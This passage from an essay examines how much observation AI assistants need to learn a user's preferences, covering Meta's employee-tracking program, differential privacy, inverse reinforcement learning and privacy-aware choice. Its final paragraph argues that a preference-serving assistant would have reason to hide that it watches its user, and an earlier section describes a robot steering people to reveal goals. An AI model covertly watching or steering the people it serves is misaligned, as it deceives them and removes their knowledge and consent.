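Meta wanted to learn how people use computers and had no need to learn what any particular employee wanted. But it collected the same kind of records that Shaikh and colleagues use to model a person, and it could also promote or dismiss the employees it recorded. A spokesman told Reuters that Meta would use the data only to train models and never for performance reviews. In the same report, Reuters said that Meta planned to lay off a tenth of its workforce starting May 20. It also quoted an executive's vision of a workplace where agents "primarily do the work," which meant that employees were supplying examples for software that might replace them.

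They also had little legal protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law puts no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in general terms. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said that European law would probably prohibit such a program. German courts, for instance, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

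More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the program by June, warning among other things that the data might leak. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. Hale (2026) adds in *We have heard your concerns* that they could ask for a permanent exemption, but that Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

Later that month the petitioners' fear came true. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that 45,000 data tables had been open to anyone inside the company. An internal security notice listed private conversations and "people and performance data" among the contents. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, and suspended the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that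 the program was still suspended in September, and that Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on them.

In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used AI and keystroke monitoring to choose people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Meta says its workforce decisions are "made by people" (Tilo 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). Both could be true, since a manager can make the final choice from a list that a program drew up. The allegation is unproven, and the leak is much better evidence of what can go wrong. But even if the allegation is false, employees could not check for themselves whether Meta had kept its promise, which is the position republicans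 describe.

### What local processing leaves

Recall and the general user model show one technical answer to the power objection. Shaikh and colleagues ran the general user model on computers that they or the user controlled. If both the records and the model stay on Harriet's own computer, a company cannot sell her records, train on them, lose them along with everyone else's or hand them over to a court. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users with no part in the dispute. The order was in force for several months.

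Local processing doesn't stop a court from ordering Harriet to produce the records herself, but it means she would know about the demand and could contest it. That gives her more power even if she loses.

Encryption offers a user less protection against people close to her. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025), from a security company, warns about anyone who can get to the computer and knows or can guess its PIN, which often includes an abusive husband. Without Recall, he might find messages his wife had not deleted, but with it he could also search for the word "shelter" and find a page she had read once and closed. Encryption doesn't stop him because the software treats anyone with the PIN as the owner.

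It also doesn't protect Harriet from an employer that owns the computer, because whoever controls the device controls the records kept on it. Microsoft can prevent administrators from opening Recall's snapshots, but an employer can install other software, as Meta did.

### What differential privacy can hide

A second technical answer lets a company learn from many people without learning much about any one of them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data make little difference to what a calculation reveals. It works by adding random noise. A calculation M is differentially private if, for every two sets of records D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

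Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much privacy the person can lose, so a smaller ε protects them better. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If δ is zero, no result can be more than exp(ε) times as likely with Harriet's true data as with any other data she might have had. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result can then change the odds between two hypotheses about her data by at most a factor of exp(ε).

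For example, an airline could ask 1,000 travelers whether they prefer aisle seats. Each traveler secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who prefers the aisle says "yes" 75 percent of the time, and someone who doesn't says "yes" 25 percent of the time. A "yes" from Harriet therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers the aisle by 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

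The airline can still learn about the group. If 600 of the travelers prefer the aisle, it should expect about 550 to say "yes." It subtracts the 250 it would expect if nobody preferred the aisle, then doubles the remaining 300 to get 600. Chance would usually throw this estimate off by no more than about 30 people.

This is a good way to train a shared model, such as one that knows how travelers in general choose seats. The guarantee is of no use to Harriet against her own assistant, whose job is to find out what she in particular wants. Suppose she scrambled her preference in this way before the assistant saw it, and the assistant began with even odds. The best it could do with one scrambled answer is this:

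| ε | Most that one answer can multiply the odds | Best chance of booking the right seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 4.6 | 99 | 99% |

With strong privacy the assistant does hardly better than chance, and by the time it is reliable it knows her preference. Collecting more answers leads to the same result more slowly, because privacy losses add up. After three scrambled answers at ε = 1.1, the odds on her preference could reach 27 to 1, the same as after three bookings with no noise.

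An assistant's actions can also reveal information that noise was added to hide. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) trained programs to cross 24 small grids, using eight methods of adding noise during training. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards from each program's behavior. Stricter privacy settings did not make the rewards harder to reconstruct, and the researchers concluded that adding privacy protections in training does not guarantee that a program's rewards stay private.

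The experiment's definition of privacy covered only small differences between reward functions, so it didn't guarantee that a whole set of goals would stay hidden, and the grids are far simpler than a person's life. An error that stays the same at every setting also doesn't establish how accurate the reconstructions were. But the worry still applies to Harriet's assistant, whose bookings other people can see.

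### If the user owned everything

Suppose Harriet owned the computer, the records and the model, that the software sent nothing out, and that she could inspect, correct or delete whatever it had stored. There is a good case that little of the power objection would remain. No company would have surplus data to sell or an interest other than hers to serve, and nobody could change the terms without her consent. The file would be like a diary, and people do not usually think that keeping a diary puts the writer in someone else's power.

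Such an assistant could even give Harriet power she lacks now. Hotels, insurers and advertisers already have models of their customers, and most customers have nothing comparable. An assistant that knew she would pay $180 for a room could bargain for a lower price without revealing that figure, as a good agent does. Aguirre and colleagues imagine loyal assistants that spot scams, tell websites about their users' privacy preferences and help people with common interests act together. If the problem is an imbalance of knowledge, taking assistants away from ordinary people would not correct it.

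Separate ownership also makes mass abuse harder. The occupiers of the Netherlands could use one register, but a government that wanted the records of a million people like Harriet would have to seize and unlock a million computers.

The case depends on conditions that few products meet. Most users cannot inspect the software they run, and a single update from its maker could reach those million computers overnight. Many commercial assistants process data on company servers, as Chronicle does with the screenshots it selects. Even a record that its user fully owned would contain facts about other people, who do not own it. Aguirre and colleagues concede that loyal assistants would do nothing to stop a user with bad intentions.

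Ownership also protects Harriet less when someone else can set the terms. An employer could ask applicants to share their assistants' summaries of how they work, or an insurer could offer a discount to customers who connected theirs. Harriet would be free to refuse, but she might need the job or the discount. Her defender can answer that people already face such demands over bank statements and medical records, and that the law can forbid them, as it already forbids some. That is true, but her assistant's record would also include her searches, her messages and a running estimate of what she will do next. The law would have to protect a record that employers and insurers want far more than a bank statement, and Harriet could make it less tempting only by letting her assistant keep less.

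## How much observation an assistant needs

If Harriet lets her assistant keep less, how much help she loses depends on what it can learn from each kind of record. Some of her preferences show only in rare situations, which is a reason to observe her in a wide range of them. But the assistant learns less each time it repeats the same kind of observation, so there is also reason to stop early. Some questions about what she wants can't be answered from any record of her behavior, however long.

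### Preferences that show only in rare situations

Harriet books flights several times a year, but she may choose a care home for a parent only once. A program that saw only her bookings would have little basis for predicting how she would choose the home. Observing more of her life would help, as it did when Shaikh's assistant saw a private message about a wedding and looked for a suit.

Even complete recording is a slow way to learn about rare events. Suppose a certain kind of situation comes up in Harriet's life about once in ten years, at random. When it does, a complete record of the past year has only about a 10 percent chance of containing an earlier example, and a complete record of the past ten years has about a 63 percent chance. The assistant might guess her preferences from more ordinary evidence, such as how often she visits her parent and what she gives up to do so. It could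 also ask her. People can state even preferences that appear in no record, such as what color they would like the sky to be, which is Russell's example.

There is little direct evidence on how broadly an assistant needs to observe someone. In separate tests, the general user model that Shaikh and colleagues built was about as accurate with email alone as with whole screens. But these tests sample the statements the model generated about a person, which mostly concern everyday activity, so they would probably miss a rare preference that mattered a great deal.

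### Longer records and more varied ones

Each aisle seat Harriet books raises her program's confidence by less than the one before. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for an agent that always acts in its own best interest. Every observation rules out some of the goals the agent might have had. As observations accumulate, fewer possible goals remain, so a given observation never rules out more of them by coming later.

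In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value a square called y, but less, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An observer could watch the agent in this maze forever without finding out which is true, but moving the walls would reveal the answer. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In another, it settles at y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a fifth, as in their experiments, y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

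Amin and Singh tested this on simulated agents in grids of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. A program watched the agent and estimated the value of every square. The researchers scored the program by its largest error on any square.

| What the program watched | Worst error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best settings the researchers found | more than 5 |
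| 25 mazes generated at random | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes the program chose for what they would reveal | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is nearly the difference between a square worth 1 and a square worth nothing, so after the random mazes the program still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The program that chose its mazes reached the same error after 16 mazes. Learning was easier here than it would be with a person, because the agents made no mistakes and the program saw what each would do from every square in the maze. Nobody can see what a person would do in every situation. But the comparison supports recording a little about many parts of Harriet's life instead of a lot about one part.

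Even a perfect record of someone's behavior in one setting does not fully determine her rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider someone who chooses by the noisy formula that makes better options more likely. If she faces 100 situations with four possible actions in each, her rewards consist of 400 numbers. Knowing exactly how often she takes each action in each situation gives only 300 independent numbers, so 100 remain undetermined. The record does not show how much of an action's appeal comes from what she enjoys now and how much from what she expects later.

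Suppose Harriet swims every morning. She may love swimming, or she may dislike it and do it for her health, and her assistant can't tell which just by watching her swim, however many mornings it watches. If her doctor tells her that walking would do her as much good and she keeps swimming, her assistant learns that she enjoys it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two sufficiently different settings is enough to recover the rewards, except for a constant that doesn't affect behavior. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing one person whose surroundings change while her goals stay the same would also be enough.

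### What no record can settle

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell described a more basic problem, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit any observed behavior. The simplest is a constant, which gives every outcome the same score. If Harriet does not care where she sits, she loses nothing by taking the aisle every time, so a thousand aisle seats are consistent with complete indifference. Observing behavior in different mazes doesn't help either, since a constant reward makes every action in every maze equally good.

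Researchers rule out a constant reward function by assumption. Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The noisy-choice formula instead assumes that an indifferent person would take the aisle seat only about half the time. Both assumptions are sensible, but neither comes from the observed behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a problem that is much harder to assume away. They describe a person by what she wants and by a "planner," which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any set of wants, there is some planner that would produce exactly those actions. Harriet's aisle seats fit at least three descriptions of her:

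- She wants the aisle and chooses what she wants.
- She wants the window and always chooses the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and takes the aisle out of habit.

All three predict the same bookings on every flight she will take, but an assistant that believed she wanted the window would book her the seat she has always avoided.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse description, however absurd it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write the explanation down. By that measure the perverse description is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the wants and the planner takes only two minus signs. The habit description may be simpler than either, since it needs nothing beyond the actions themselves. A true description has to specify each of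 Harriet's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

The proof that reversed and empty explanations are about as simple as any others holds for any reasonable programming language. The claim that a sensible account must be much longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence about how people disagree over what is rational.

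Speech has the same problem. Saying "I want the aisle" is also an action, and a planner that made people state the opposite of their wishes would explain it equally well. But people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation, and that a machine would need some of these too. Examples would be that people mostly do what they want and mean what they say.

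### Assumptions that restore learning

With a modest assumption about how an agent chooses, a program can infer much about the agent's preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an agent follows the noisy-choice formula but did not assume how reliable the agent is. Their program estimated this reliability (the β in the formula) together with the preferences. It accurately recovered the preferences of an agent that acted poorly by its own standards, and worked out better behavior than the agent had shown.

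The same assumption does harm when people err in a consistent direction. Suppose Harriet means to be asleep by eleven but reads until one. A program that treats errors as random will take a month of late nights as strong evidence that she wants to be up until one, and more observation will only make it more certain of the wrong answer. A single remark from Harriet that she wishes she went to bed earlier would be better evidence than the whole month, provided the program assumes she means it.

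People are also still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) study what a program can learn from someone like this, such as a viewer who samples many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the program knows only that her choices improve until they are nearly as good as the best one, it can find her favorite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values the other options, because someone who has settled on thrillers gives no sign of whether she finds comedies tolerable or dreadful.

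If she instead keeps choosing by the noisy formula while her estimates of what she likes steadily improve, the program can work out how much she values each option from how often she picks it. Her lapses are informative, since a viewer who still watches a comedy one night in four probably likes comedies more than one who watches them twice a year. The table lists the main gaps in a record of behavior and what would close them.

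| What the record leaves open | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she cares at all | She always takes the aisle | An assumption that indifferent people vary their choices |
| Whether she wants the act or its result | She swims every morning | A different situation, or a question |
| How much she cares | She always pays the same fee for the aisle | A different price, or a question |
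| Whether she wants it or is making a mistake | She reads until one | An assumption about how people err |

### Asking a well-chosen question

Suppose an aisle seat is worth somewhere between $0 and $160 to Harriet, and her airline always charges $30 for it. Her first purchase shows that the seat is worth at least $30 to her, and later purchases at the same price add no information. An assistant could ask if she would pay $80, then $40 or $120 depending on her answer. Four questions of this kind would narrow the value to a $10 range.

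Amin and Singh use the same halving in their strongest result, which assumes that a program can put an agent in any situation. Each situation offers the agent a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. By their method, about 21 situations would be enough to value 100 outcomes to within 1 percent of the distance between the best and the worst. The number of situations needed grows slowly with the number of outcomes because one situation can test many outcomes at once.

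Real people's answers are less dependable than a simulated agent's. People tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. Answering questions also takes up their time, and someone has to know what to ask. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model chose the questions, interviewing people in open-ended conversation about matters such as which articles they would like to read. The model often learned more from these conversations than from instructions people wrote or examples they labeled, and the conversations brought up considerations people had not thought of beforehand.

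An assistant can also be limited to a fixed number of questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model questions a new user for a limited number of turns and then writes a profile of the user's preferences. The model that answers the user's problem receives this profile, with instructions to rely only on preferences the user mentioned and to use neutral defaults for everything else. With such a limit, the user knows in advance how much the assistant will try to find out.

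The test of Tempo, the program that inferred people's goals from screenshots, is the most direct comparison of asking people questions with watching what they do. The screenshots were good evidence of what people were doing, and the answers to the twelve questions added evidence of what mattered to them.

Watching lets an assistant learn without interrupting a person at work, who may not want to stop and explain. But an observer often has to wait for an action that reveals what the person wants. In one test for *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a person and must guess which two colored blocks they want to join. If it guesses late, it has little time left to help, but if it guesses wrong early, it moves the wrong blocks and has to change course, which can lose more time than it saves.

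*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) explains that the wait can be long because many different goals begin with the same actions. It proposes that the robot plan its own moves to bring the person sooner to a point where people with different goals would act differently. The robot then learns more from less watching, but it does so by steering the person. An assistant could do the same by choosing which flights to show Harriet together, and she might object to that more than to being asked a question.

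A less intrusive assistant could learn only from corrections. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that carries out a series of tasks for a person. She shows it what she would have done only when its action is surprisingly worse than her own would have been, so the agent doesn't observe her behavior while things go well. She does have to put up with some mistakes, which would be acceptable for seats but not for medicines.

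### Interviews and simulated people

An interview collects a lot of information in a short time, with the person's knowledge. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. Because people's answers can change, the participants also took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The model matched the participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers.

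A simulation given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71 percent on the same measure. When the researchers deleted a random four fifths of each transcript, the score was still 79 percent. About 24 minutes' worth of interview therefore added about 8 points, roughly five times as much per minute as the other 96 minutes, which added about 6.

Those figures concern opinions. The interviews gave no clear advantage in predicting how people divided money in economic games, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulations of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulations. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.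 The detailed personal data helped the models tell people apart but did little to help them predict anyone's exact answer.

Park's simulations answered general survey questions of the kind a two-hour life interview covers well, while the 19 studies included many new topics and experiments. Newer models may close some of the gap. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a detailed profile from one part of someone's life will predict their choices in another, which is the hope behind recording all of it.

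### Reading what people have already arranged

In 2019 Rohin Shah, with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and others, turned the idea behind Russell's window-peering alien into an algorithm. A robot arrives in a place where a person has been living and sees only its present state. For each set of preferences the person might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led to that state. It then gives more weight to the preferences that make the state more likely.

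In one simulated room, a vase stands where people would naturally walk. If nobody had cared about it, it would probably be broken, so an intact vase is evidence that people went out of their way to avoid it. A robot told only to reach a door learned to go around the vase too. When the vase stood in a corner that nobody had reason to cross, finding it intact was not evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot did not learn to protect it. The method detects only preferences that people have made an effort to satisfy. It also needs a good model of how the place works and some idea of how long the person has been there.

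An assistant could learn in this way from how Harriet has sorted her folders, which alerts she has turned off, or which evenings she keeps free. It would need only one look, not a continuing record, though one look can still reveal a lot.

### Recommenders that run on less data

Companies already use recommender systems to learn preferences at a large scale, so these systems offer a practical test of how much data is enough. In 2020 Asia Biega and colleagues applied the GDPR's principle of data minimization to them, using film ratings and location records. They gave a recommender only part of each test user's history and compared its predictions with those it made from the full history. On average, the loss in quality was often small.

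The average concealed that some users lost much more than others. If 90 users in 100 lose nothing and 10 lose a fifth of the quality, the average loss is only 2 percent. A company that kept just enough data to protect the average would comply with one reading of the law but serve those ten people badly. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguished a standard for the average from a standard for each user. A standard for each user would have to let the company keep more data about people whose tastes are hard to predict.

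Later work has tried to determine when a system should stop collecting data. Divya Shanmugam, Biega and others (2022) fitted a curve to a system's performance as its data grew and ended collection once the curve predicted too little further gain. Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto (2023) studied decisions such as loans, where a program usually requires every item on a form. Their method collects one item at a time and stops when the remaining answers would not change the result. In some of their tests, decisions were as accurate as before when people disclosed as little as 10 percent of their information.

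Such a stopping rule suits an assistant with a definite task. Harriet's program could stop recording her seats after three bookings, because a fourth would rarely change which seat it books. It is harder to say when an assistant for the whole of life should stop, since a record that is useless for today's tasks might help with a future one. Limiting data may also protect people from privacy attacks less than the legal principle suggests, as Prakhar Ganesh, Fioretto and others (2025) found when they cut data sets down to what a model needs.

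### Learning to help from actions alone

Assistance games test Russell's own proposal most directly, because the machine must learn the person's goal while helping her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-wrote, analyzes a game with many rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both then receive the same payoff, between 0 and 1.

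The assistant in this model learns from slightly more than the person's actions. It never sees the preference, but it sees the payoff after each round, so in practice it would need a rating or some other sign of how well its help had worked. The researchers prove that with this feedback, person and assistant can efficiently learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows.

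They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. This is true even if a single planner chooses both players' strategies and learns the person's exact preference at the end of every round. The limit therefore comes from the difficulty of finding good strategies, and watching the person more closely would not raise it.

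An agreement made beforehand does speed up learning. Without one, the total shortfall grows roughly with the number of rounds to the power 3/4. If the person and the assistant share a code that lets her announce a change of plan through a sequence of actions, the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that means a shortfall of 100 instead of 1,000. The assistant sees the same kind of evidence in both cases but can interpret it better with the code. The main weakness is that the person must also follow a learning algorithm and rarely change her strategy, which few people would do.

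*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant with real people in a simplified version of Minecraft, a building game. The player has a blueprint for a house, which the assistant cannot see and must infer from what the player does. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ different blueprints are possible. In one example, the assistant watches the player mark the outline of a foundation and then digs out the rest. In another, the assistant builds a wall too high, the player removes one block, and the assistant removes the other extra blocks.

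In simulations, a model of a human player needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to copy an expert helper built only 3 percent. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the first assistant than alone.

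This is strong evidence that a machine can help without being told the goal. The assistant saw everything in the game, including every block the player placed or removed, but nothing of the player's life outside it. The result supports close observation of the task, but gives no reason to think that access to other data, such as the player's email, would have made its help more useful.

### The people observed instead

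The assistant in *AssistanceZero* could learn so quickly because it had practiced on a data set of existing houses, so it already predicted straight walls and roofs on top. Its model of a human player came from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Other systems that succeeded with little data also relied on data from other people. The recommenders in Biega's study had data on what other users liked, and the program that predicted people's data permissions could start from the decisions of others. Language models use patterns from the writing of a vast number of people, most of whom never agreed to help build an assistant.

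An assistant can thus observe Harriet less if somebody has already observed many other people in detail. This can be fair. Park's participants, for example, were paid volunteers who knew what the interviews were for, and differential privacy can hide any one contributor's data in a shared model. But data minimization for each new user does not reduce total observation by as much as it reduces observation of that user, and if everyone insisted on it, nobody would supply the full records the patterns come from.

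A program that starts from other people's patterns has to observe unusual people more. Suppose that 90 percent of travelers prefer the aisle, that travelers choose the seat they prefer about three times in four, and that the program starts with these beliefs about everyone. Harriet's friend prefers the window. The odds that he wants the aisle start at 9 to 1, and each window seat he chooses divides them by 3. He has to choose the window three times before the program is 75 percent sure of his preference, while a program that started with even odds would need one choice. The typical traveler gets good service with no observation at all. Peng and colleagues found a difference of this sort in their simulations, which were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate.

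### The missing experiment

In most existing measurements, predictions of what someone will allow, say or do improve quickly with the first few answers or records and then more slowly. The phone study found that long records still improve predictions for some people.

Nearly all of these studies measure accuracy, which is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps. Correctly guessing Harriet's next action may be useless to her, while one correct guess about what she would want in an emergency could help her more than many others. The Minecraft study did measure help, but in a world with one task. No published study appears to have varied how much access the same assistant has to the same people's lives and measured how much better off they were.

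Such an experiment would have each person use three assistants in random order over several months. One could only ask questions, one could see a single application, and one could see the whole screen. The experiment would measure time saved, mistakes made and how many decisions people still endorsed a month later. It would have to include people who would not normally agree to be recorded, although people who know they are being watched may behave differently. The researchers would need to stage rare events, such as a canceled flight or a sudden illness in the family, because few would happen during the study. They would also need to run each assistant with and without patterns learned from other people, because otherwise a good result for the one that only asks questions might come more from other people's data than from its questions.

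## Whether people who know they are watched still reveal what they want

Anyone who agrees to use an assistant that learns from her behavior will know that it is recording her. If she cares what it will conclude about her, her choices will depend on what she is willing to show as well as on what she wants. The assistant records only the choices, so they are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

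### Alice and the political blogs

Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, worked out how much an observer can learn from someone who knows they are being watched. In their example, Alice chooses among three political blogs, *a*, *b* and *c*. She likes *a* best, but she knows that a company or government agency is monitoring her, and she doesn't want it to know her politics. She may follow *b* instead because she would rather the observer think she prefers it.

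Economists usually infer that someone who picks *x* when *y* is also available prefers *x* to *y*, a rule called revealed preference. Alice expects the observer to reason this way, so she ranks pairs, each made up of a blog and the comparisons that choosing it would reveal, rather than blogs alone. If all three blogs are on offer, choosing *a* reveals "*a* over *b*" and "*a* over *c*," and choosing *b* reveals "*b* over *a*" and "*b* over *c*."

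The paper makes two assumptions about how she ranks these pairs. First, for any given blog, she prefers to reveal fewer comparisons. Second, she has a stable ranking of the blogs themselves, so when a and b would reveal the same information, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that information is. The observer wants to learn this ranking.

In most areas of economics, assumptions like these rule out a good deal of behavior, but here they rule out nothing. For any record of choices and any ranking of the blogs, some set of privacy concerns would lead a person with that ranking to make those choices, so Alice always has what Cummings and colleagues call an "alibi."

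This is because both assumptions are about comparisons Alice never faces. The first is about two ways of getting the same blog, but a menu offers each blog only once. The second is about two blogs that would reveal the same information, but two blogs on one menu always reveal different information, since choosing a reveals that a beats b and choosing b reveals the opposite.

The proof also has to show that the assumptions can't contradict her choices indirectly, through a chain of preferences that leads back to its start. A step that relies on the first assumption can't be part of such a circle, because it always leads to a pair that reveals more, and no other step leads to one that reveals less. The remaining steps come from her choices or her ranking. A step from her ranking changes the blog but keeps the revealed comparisons, which produces pairs such as "blog c, revealing a over b." No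 menu offers that pair, so her choices can't continue the chain. Further steps can only go down her ranking, so the chain never returns to its start.

Cummings (2014), in lecture notes also titled *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, gives an example. Alice chooses a disposable camera over a simple digital one, but when an advanced camera is added to the options, she chooses the simple digital one. An economist who ignored privacy would have to call her irrational, because she has chosen each of the first two cameras over the other. But she may dislike new technology and fear that people will laugh at her for it. She would then be embarrassed to reveal that she prefers a disposable camera to an advanced one, but wouldn't mind revealing that she prefers a simple digital one.

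The result still holds if the observer designs the menus to learn as much as possible. Choosing the mazes worked very well on Amin and Singh's simulated agents, but it would teach the observer nothing about Alice's ranking.

The theorem is about what her choices can rule out, not what is likely. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents, it shows that an observer needs an assumption that can't be learned from the recorded behavior. A program can still learn people's preferences from their airline seat choices if it assumes that few of them care who knows their seat. That assumption is probably sound, but a similar one about politics, illness or debt would be much less so.

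### If she expects the observer to allow for her caution

In this model, Alice thinks the observer is naive. The real observer could be as sophisticated as a reader of the paper and still learn nothing about her ranking. But Alice might follow the observer's reasoning one step further and realize that her switch between cameras could show she is hiding something, which she may also want to keep private.

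Cummings and colleagues model concern for privacy with levels. A person at level 0 doesn't care what her choices reveal, and a person at level 1 cares what they reveal about her preferences. A person at level 2 believes that the observer expects her to be at level 1, so she also cares what her choices reveal about her concern for privacy. The levels continue without end. The researchers prove that at every level above 0, any choices are compatible with any ranking of the options.

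They also argue that she has no reason to go past level 2. Inconsistent choices can prove that she isn't at level 0, but any choices are compatible with level 1, so nothing she does could prove to the observer that she is above level 1.

### What a stronger assumption reveals

To learn anything, the observer must assume more about how Alice weighs privacy. Cummings and colleagues propose an additive model, in which each blog x has a worth u(x) and revealing that she prefers x to y costs her v(x, y):

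value of choosing x = u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every other blog y on the menu

Suppose a reader values blog a at 10 and blog b at 8. She loses 5 if she is seen to prefer a, and 1 if she is seen to prefer b. Following a is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, and following b is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so she follows b. A naive observer concludes that she prefers b.

Choices could show that this model is wrong. Suppose that adding blog c to the menu makes her switch from b to a. Both were on the menu before, so under the model the switch must come from what each choice now reveals. Revealing that she prefers b to c must bother her more than revealing that she prefers a to c. For example, she would switch if the value to her of choosing b fell from 7 to 3 and the value of choosing a fell only from 5 to 4.5.

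Suppose that adding a fourth blog, d, makes her switch from a to b when the choice was between a and b, from b to c when it was between b and c, and from c to a when it was between c and a. Under the additive model, she must then mind revealing that she prefers a to d more than revealing that she prefers b to d. She must also mind revealing b over d more than c over d, and c over d more than a over d. No numbers satisfy all three conditions, so the model is false of anyone who chooses this way.

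Checking for such circles is quick but can miss some violations. A full test needs an inequality for every blog she passed over on every menu, and a linear program to look for numbers that satisfy them all. With 20 blogs there are more than a million possible menus and more than nine million inequalities. In practice the observer would have too little data, because nobody chooses from that many menus.

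Even with complete data, the observer would learn only part of what it wanted. Cummings writes that once the observer has found numbers that fit Alice's choices, it can learn her ranking from the worths, but other numbers always fit equally well. Suppose the worth of a is 4 lower, and what she loses by revealing that she prefers anything else to a is 4 higher. On any menu that includes a, every choice then leaves her 4 worse off, either because a is worth less or because she loses more by passing it over, so her choices stay the same on every menu.

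| | One set of numbers | Another that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of blog a | 10 | 6 |
| Worth of blog b | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of revealing a over b | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of revealing b over a | 1 | 5 |
| Value of choosing a | 5 | 1 |
| Value of choosing b | 7 | 3 |

Alice prefers a on the first set of numbers and b on the second, so her choices can show which revelations bother her more. They can't show which blog she likes better unless the observer also assumes a limit on how much privacy matters to her. If no revelation bothers her by more than 5, she will choose any blog worth at least 5 more to her than the other, whoever is watching. An observer who sees her pick b can then conclude that a is worth at most 5 more to her than b.

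The model also assumes that the costs add up, that revealing the same comparison twice counts twice, and that she never wants to be seen. Cummings and colleagues mention conspicuous consumption as an exception to the last assumption. Someone may follow a serious newspaper because she wants the observer to think she reads it.

### Why secret watching gives better evidence

If Alice didn't know about the observer, she would choose a, and the observer would correctly conclude that she prefers it. Cummings and colleagues suggest that organizations such as Google and the US National Security Agency (NSA) may dislike discussing what they monitor partly because observation stops working once people know about it.

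Even a machine built on Russell's principles, with no goal except to satisfy Alice's preferences, would have a reason to hide that it was watching her. A program that watched her openly would recommend blogs like b, worth 8 to her, while one that watched secretly would recommend blogs like a, worth 10, and so help her more. Designers would strengthen that reason if they judged programs by how well they predicted people's private choices.

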